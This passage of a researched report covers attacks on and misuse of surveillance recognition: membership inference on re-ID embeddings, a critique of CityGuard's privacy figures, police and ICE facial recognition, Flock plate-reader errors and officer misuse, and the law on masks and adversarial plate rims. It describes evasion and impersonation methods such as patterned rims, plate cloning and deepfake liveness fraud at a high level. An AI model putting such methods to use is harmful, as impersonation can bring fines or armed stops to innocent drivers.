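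Gao and colleagues then assumed an attacker who trains on a different re-ID network and dataset from the target's. Distances in the two systems have different scales, so the attack sorts the reference pictures by how much their distances vary and rescales the distances. The attacker still needs the target's embeddings and some reference pictures from the same source as the target's data.

This version was right for 74% to 95% of pictures on three older networks, but only 54% to 66% on the newer TransReID. Some of these figures make the attack look more effective than it is. In the MSMT17 dataset, 74% of the pictures belong to the test part. If the evaluation used the whole dataset, as the paper's description suggests, always answering "not used" would be right 74% of the time. The attack was right for only 74% to 81% of pictures in that dataset on two of the older networks. The DukeMTMC-reID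 results are more convincing because that dataset's two parts are nearly equal in size, and the attack was right for 92% to 95% of its pictures on HACNN.

### Adding noise to embeddings

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CityGuard*, propose a person re-ID system that adds random noise to each embedding before storing it. Their aim is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what an observer sees. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let M be the process that releases noisy embeddings. For any set O of possible outputs, the guarantee is

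P[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in O] + δ

Here ε measures privacy loss, not the pixel budget of an attack, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 2, one person's data can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ, which was one in 100,000 in the accuracy tests.

To achieve this, CityGuard shortens any embedding longer than a limit B, so that no two can be more than 2B apart. It then adds noise to every number in the embedding, with a standard deviation of at least

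σ = 2B · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The assumed attacker is "honest but curious", meaning they use the search service as intended but try to learn more from the embeddings. They may know where the cameras are, hold part of a stolen gallery and choose each query based on earlier answers. The design assumes the network's weights stay secret, whereas the attack on hidden galleries assumed the attacker had them.

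The table shows the reported drop in accuracy on Market-1501 and how well a membership inference attack worked. Precision is the share of pictures the attack labelled as training pictures that were in the training set.

| Privacy level | Rank-1 | mAP | Precision of membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 97.5% | 96.5% | 81.5% |
| ε = 2 | 90.8% | 86.0% | 54.3% |
| ε = 1 | 86.4% | 79.6% | 51.2% |

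By these figures, accepting a loss of 6.7 points in rank-1 accuracy and 10.5 points in mAP would bring the attack close to guessing. But the attack used each embedding separately, which was the weaker approach in Gao and colleagues' tests. The paper reports no equivalent test of attacks that use distances between embeddings or of attacks that reconstruct a person's appearance.

The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the noise formula. With B = 1, δ = 1/100,000 and ε = 2, the formula gives a standard deviation of 4.8. Comparing a probe of length 1 with a noisy gallery embedding adds a random error of about 4.8 to their similarity, while true similarities lie between −1 and 1. In a gallery of thousands, the top match should be close to random, yet the reported rank-1 accuracy is 90.8%. A different B would not help, because the noise grows in proportion to it. It is difficult to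 see how the search could work so well unless the tests used much less noise than the formula requires. If they did, the results don't show how much accuracy is lost by providing privacy at ε = 2.

Repeated searches weaken the guarantee further. For *k* queries, the paper gives a total of

kε + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

where δ′ is another small allowance. It states that 100 queries at ε = 0.3 each, with δ′ at one in 100,000, add up to no more than 4.0. Its own formula gives about 44, which is too large to protect anyone in practice. Elsewhere the paper uses ε = 0.03 per query, which does keep the total for 100 queries to about 4.6. At the δ of one in a million used in that example, however, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 350 on embeddings of length 1.

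## Who is affected when recognition is defeated or misused

Police and immigration officers scan far more faces and vehicles than any experiment on defeating recognition has. Most of the people they scan have no connection with a crime. A few are harmed when the software is wrong, and others are harmed when an officer uses a correct result for the wrong purpose.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

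Live facial recognition compares everyone who passes a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, describes this use in *Live Facial Recognition*, and also a second use in which an officer takes a picture and searches with it.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, London police tested live facial recognition cameras fixed to lampposts and similar structures in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people walked past and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The force planned to bring the same kind of camera to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

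The government calls the Croydon pilot a success. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. It doesn't compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras, so some of the fall may have had other causes. It also reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions.

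A trial by London's rail police had much weaker results. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The cameras produced one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests.

None of these figures measures how many wanted people passed the cameras unrecognised. Police can count false alerts because officers stop the person flagged and check who they are. Nobody checks a person who triggers no alert, so a successful disguise doesn't appear in the statistics. To measure how often disguises work, a force would have to put volunteers on a test watchlist and send them past the cameras with and without disguises.

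The technology is also spreading to immigration enforcement. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes government documents that set out its use for administrative cases, with safeguards. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in Britain, warns that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag people wrongly. More accurate recognition would not prevent this, because the system would have identified the person correctly but retrieved an incorrect record.

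### Face searches by US immigration officers

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they stop in the street. According to *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026), the app searches a range of government databases and returns biographical details, including any order to remove the person from the country. Agents have also used it on American citizens.

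Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, write that the app was integral to a large immigration operation in Minnesota in 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests. Their article is an opinion piece by advocates, and the city's total doesn't show how many arrests depended on a face search.

ICE plans to give local police a second app, the ICE Task Force Module. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) puts the number of departments at more than 1,200, in 32 states, and the size of the database at 250 million. Anderson's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that some local police already had one by June 2026.

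A database of that size makes false matches hard to avoid. If the software compared a probe photo separately with 250 million stored faces, and its threshold allowed one false match per million comparisons, the average search would return about 250 wrong people. Limiting the risk of any false match to one search in a hundred would require a threshold that allows only one per 25 billion comparisons, and the software would then miss more true matches. ICE's software may search in another way or show only the best result, so these figures are not estimates of its error rate. However, Cox's outlet, 404 Media, reported that Mobile Fortify misidentified one woman twice.

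Nate Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told Cox that the planned app would give a system known to produce false matches to thousands of local officers with no training in immigration decisions. He also objected that it keeps people's data for 15 years.

### Flock's network and the cities leaving it

More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use Flock Safety's technology, the company told NPR. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) also cites DeFlock, an advocacy group that maps licence plate readers, which had counted more than 130,000 readers from all makers on American streets. The magazine Reason put the total at 137,000 by late August 2026. Police can search the readers' records for a car's past movements, predict its route and list other vehicles seen near it, usually without asking a judge.

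The best argument for Flock's camera network comes from cases such as the shooting at Brown University in December 2025, where a gunman killed two people and wounded eight. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup facing growing backlash against surveillance capitalism*, describes how police began with a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates, but had no plate number. More than 70 Flock cameras had recorded the car 14 times since the start of the month. Officers got the number from the pictures, and within a week it led them to a rental company and then to a storage unit in New Hampshire. If the plate had been covered, the cameras would still have recorded the car, though not its number. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says the cameras help solve crimes every day that would otherwise go unsolved, and a preliminary study suggests they deter car theft.

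Many residents are unconvinced by the cameras. DeFlock counts at least 100 cities that have switched off their cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. Gioino's narrower count is 82 Flock contracts ended since 2021. Either number is at most about 2% of the 5,000 communities where Flock operates, so the network remains largely intact. People have also vandalised cameras in at least 36 states.

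Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* reports 23 federal lawsuits against Flock, most of them filed in 2026. A federal court in northern California has combined several into one case, which began with a claim that Flock breaks a state law on sharing plate data.

### Wrong matches and misread plates

A single misread character can lead armed police to stop the wrong car. In 2009, a police camera in San Francisco read a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7, which produced the plate number of a stolen grey truck. According to the federal appeals court's 2014 ruling in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, officers stopped her at gunpoint, made her kneel and handcuffed her. Checking her plate or comparing her Lexus with the description of the truck would have exposed the mistake. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the stop was lawful.

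It is harder to establish how often plate readers make such mistakes. Anderson's report on the vandalism cites a 2024 analysis by a California police department, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts it sent to officers. This is probably the same analysis as Roseville's, which Jalopnik described as showing that the cameras read only 29% of plates correctly. Jalopnik's description covers all plates, whereas the 71% figure covers only alerts. An alert occurs only when the number matches a list of wanted vehicles, which are rare, so most alerts could be wrong even if the cameras misread few plates.

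Suppose cameras read a million plates, ten of which belong to wanted cars, and misread 1% of them. If one in 400 of those 10,000 misreadings happens to match a wanted number, officers receive 25 false alerts and about ten true ones. About 71% of the alerts are then wrong, even though the cameras read 99% of plates correctly. If Anderson's description is right, the chance that five cameras all miss a plate may be far lower than the 29% reading rate implied. But the share of wrong alerts matters more to drivers, because officers act on alerts.

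A correct reading can also lead to a false accusation, because it can place a car near a crime but cannot show what the driver did there. In October 2026, a Colorado woman sued Flock and two towns after a Flock record led an officer to issue her a summons for stealing a $25 package. She had not taken it, according to *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* (Torpey, 2026).

In each of the nine documented wrongful arrests from face matches in the United States, a police officer decided to act on the result. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, cites a wrongful arrest after a face match in Britain. Neil Basu, a former head of British counter-terrorism policing, counts an officer making the final decision among the safeguards that make live recognition acceptable, but this safeguard helps only if the officer is willing to doubt the match.

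### Officers who misuse the search

The Georgia lawsuit that Torpey describes concerns a search that may have worked as designed. Tyler Murkerson sued the Coweta County sheriff and two deputies in 2024 over an arrest at a petrol station, after all the charges against him were dismissed. His second suit, filed in October 2026, alleges that the sheriff's office used Flock to retaliate against him while the first was pending.

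According to the complaint, Flock's audit log records five searches for his car between May and November 2025, each covering the cameras of more than 6,000 agencies. He has obtained the details of two of these searches, and the reasons entered were "info" and "37". Georgia law allows access to plate data only for an investigation or an activity that a law enforcement agency has initiated, and it makes misuse a crime.

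If the log is accurate, somebody searched for the car without giving a proper reason, but the log doesn't show why. Murkerson also says he saw more sheriff's vehicles near his home and business during those months, which the complaint connects to the searches. No court has ruled on any of these claims, or on whether he may represent other drivers. The complaint calls this period "197-day surveillance", but five searches are not continuous tracking. If each search returned the usual 30 days of records, the five could have covered at most 150 days.

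Other evidence suggests that misuse goes well beyond one county. In August 2026, the Washington Post found at least 50 officers who had been charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, and 46 of the cases involved Flock. One Florida officer allegedly searched for his estranged wife's vehicle more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026. Police arrested him in August 2026. NPR reports that a Texas sheriff's office used the cameras to track a woman who may have had an abortion, and that officers have searched the data for immigration enforcement without the local government's consent.

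Audit logs helped expose some of these searches but did little to prevent them. Somebody at a sheriff's office in Indiana searched more than 19,000 cameras and typed "LMAO" as the reason. In August 2026, Flock shortened its recommended data retention period and began cutting off officers who appear to be misusing the system. According to Langley, customers still decide how long to keep the data and with whom to share it. But Gioino reports that the inspector general of the Los Angeles police found at least one contract that let Flock keep data for five years and use it as it wished.

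### Whom evasion protects

The main danger to a protester may be a search made weeks later. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) accused ICE of identifying activists this way. A pattern on a scarf or a face can be designed to defeat only software that exists by the day of the march, but police who keep the footage can search it again with a newer recogniser. Someone who posted a cloaked photo has the same problem. A year after Petrelli and colleagues first tested patterned snoods, newer software recognised the wearers far more often, at least in a small gallery. A mask that covers most of the face should protect better against later searches because the footage never records the covered features.

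A migrant whose face an officer scans with a phone has even less chance of evading a match, because the officer stands close, chooses the angle and can ask the person to take off glasses or a scarf. A disguise could also put the wearer, and perhaps a stranger, in more danger. Covering the face led to more false matches in Petrelli and colleagues' trial, and a false match in an immigration app could return a stranger's record with a removal order on it.

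People fleeing abuse have a strong claim to protection, as the Florida case shows, but a patterned plate frame would protect them poorly. An abuser with police access already knows the car's make and colour and can search for those. He also needs only one good sighting, which he would usually get on a road with several cameras. Driving a different car would help more. So would requiring a valid case number for every search, which would protect everyone the police might stalk, though only the police could make that change.

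People whom the police have good reason to look for can use the same techniques. How much this would reduce arrests depends on how many of them used a disguise and how well it worked. If one in ten of the people arrested in Croydon had worn something that halved their chance of a match, police would have made about 164 arrests instead of 173. If all of them had worn it, police would have made about 87. A rare, unreliable disguise would therefore prevent few arrests, but a cheap one that worked on every system could prevent many, and its makers could not restrict it to protesters.

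AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that Mark Rowley, who leads the Metropolitan Police, argues that policing will fail if the police are not allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project objects to the idea that people who do nothing wrong have nothing to worry about. She says the US Constitution restricts the police so that people can go about their daily lives without police scrutiny. Her objection applies even to a perfectly accurate system, because accuracy makes it easier to reconstruct where an innocent person has been.

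Impersonation is much harder to justify than evasion. A protester who avoids a match does not directly harm any particular person, whereas an impersonator makes the system identify somebody else. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's printed impersonation rim sometimes made the software read a false number that the attacker had chosen. If that number belonged to a real driver, the driver could receive the attacker's fines or be stopped by armed officers, as Denise Green was. At a border or a bank, impersonating an enrolled person is identity fraud.

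### Perturbations and ordinary crime

No publicly documented crime appears to have relied on a calculated perturbation to defeat face or vehicle recognition. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, since a successful evasion produces no alert. But criminals also have simpler methods, which people often confuse with perturbations.

A deepfake imitates the victim's actual face. In a tax fraud that Shanghai prosecutors described in 2021, two people turned stolen photographs into moving faces and fed the video into an identity check through altered phones. They used the resulting accounts to issue false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The recogniser correctly matched the faces, but the identity check wrongly accepted video as a live person. A perturbation instead makes the recogniser find a match where a human observer would see none, or miss one that a human would see.

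A plate cover or flipping device hides the number from both people and software. A cloned plate is an ordinary plate carrying another car's number, so the software reads it correctly. Cloning works day and night on every brand of camera, and the offender needs no access to anybody's network. A patterned rim needs the right light and, so far, a copy of the plate reader. Retraining the plate reader would not help against cloning, but checking the car's make and colour against the plate's registration can expose a clone unless the offender copied the number from a similar car.

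### The law on recognition

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with limited exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction, to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat, and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must also permit each use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. A watchlist of everyone wanted for any offence would not meet these conditions.

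The same article bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras, the practice that cloaking was designed to resist. These biometric rules do not cover plate readers.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include remote biometric identification, to have suitable protection against adversarial attacks that poison training data or use inputs designed to make a model err. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 December 2027. A gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be is not a remote identification system under the Act, so Article 15 largely does not cover attacks on one-to-one matching.

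Britain has no specific law on police facial recognition, and forces rely on a patchwork of older rules. In November 2026, the government promised a law that would let police use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. That condition would be easy to meet in a busy part of London. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a single oversight body that would also cover other public bodies and similar technologies. It could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology if the force broke the rules. The government also wants independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, but its announcement doesn't mention tests with people who are trying to evade recognition or impersonate someone else.

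William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he pointed out that the government had not explained how it would judge whether a use was necessary and proportionate, or whether the new body would have enough money. The bill had not reached Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. Big Brother Watch wants the police to stop deploying the cameras until Parliament has legislated. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports that civil liberties groups call the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate". Jaffer's *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (2026) describes polling that found most Londoners have concerns, including errors, racial bias and privacy. The government's consultation found public support for a specific law.

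American rules vary by state. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written consent before collecting face geometry scans, and lets people sue companies that don't. The act doesn't bind state or local police. For plate readers, New Hampshire requires police to delete most records within three minutes, while Virginia has allowed police to keep them for 21 days since July 2025. This difference matters more to an innocent driver than any plate frame would, because police can't search records that have been deleted.

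Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search plate records. In October 2026, federal judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma excluded evidence from a warrantless search, which she called "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". Earlier that year, another federal court ruled for Norfolk, Virginia, without a trial, in a case challenging the city's cameras. Neither ruling binds the rest of the country.

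### Masks, covers and a rim designed to be legal

Laws on face coverings usually depend on the wearer's purpose. Section 60AA of Britain's Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police in a designated area order people to remove anything they wear mainly to conceal their identity. Nassau County in New York banned masks worn to hide identity in public in 2024, with exceptions for health and religion. German law goes further at demonstrations and prohibits any get-up designed to prevent identification, which could plausibly include face paint. Lawmakers had human observers in mind when they wrote most of these rules. A friend may still recognise someone wearing patterned glasses that defeat facial recognition, so it is unclear whether the glasses "conceal" the wearer's identity. It is even harder to apply a mask ban to a patterned shirt that leaves the face bare.

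Plate laws are more specific, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed their rim around one of them. Section 504.945 of the Texas Transportation Code makes it an offence to display a plate with certain additions. Paragraph (a)(6) covers stickers, emblems and other "insignia" that interfere with reading the plate, and paragraph (a)(7) covers, in the researchers' words, a "coating, covering, or protective substance". They argue that a poster mounted behind the plate, and visible only beyond its edges, falls under neither paragraph.

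They support this with three court decisions. *United States v. Granado* held that a plate frame is not an "insignia". *United States v. Trevino* and *State of Texas v. Johnson* found that a frame may break the law when it hides part of the plate's lettering, which their rim doesn't do. They regard other physical attacks as riskier, because a patch stuck on the plate may count as an illegal sticker, and the law expressly mentions illuminated devices that interfere with reading, which would rule out the earlier attack with spots of light.

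Their argument is reasonable but leaves out an important part of the statute. Paragraph (a)(7) also covers "other material" that "distorts angular visibility or detectability". A prosecutor could call a printed poster "other material" and use the paper's own results as evidence, because the team designed the rim to make plates harder to detect. The driver could reply that the offence concerns a plate that "has" such material, while the rim is a separate object behind the plate, and that the plate looks unchanged. The three decisions concerned frames that were not designed to confuse software, so they don't settle the question.

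Florida's law leaves much less room for that defence. Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes prohibits material "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with the plate's "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability", or with the ability to record any detail of it. An adversarial rim surrounds the plate and is meant to interfere with detection. In October 2025, a violation went from a traffic infraction to a misdemeanour punishable by up to 60 days in jail. The same reform created separate offences for buying, selling and using devices that obscure plates, which could affect sellers of adversarial frames as well as drivers. Ordinary dealer frames remain lawful if they leave the number and the registration sticker visible, according to December 2025 guidance from the state's motor vehicle department.

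Even there, a prosecutor would have to prove interference, and the rim made plates easier to read when the camera used a flash in the dark. An officer at the roadside could see an odd pattern around a legible plate but could not tell by looking whether it worked. Kalidasu and Ganapathy required their design to be legal because police have little power to stop an attack that does not clearly break a law, and the operator then has to rely on making the plate reader more robust.
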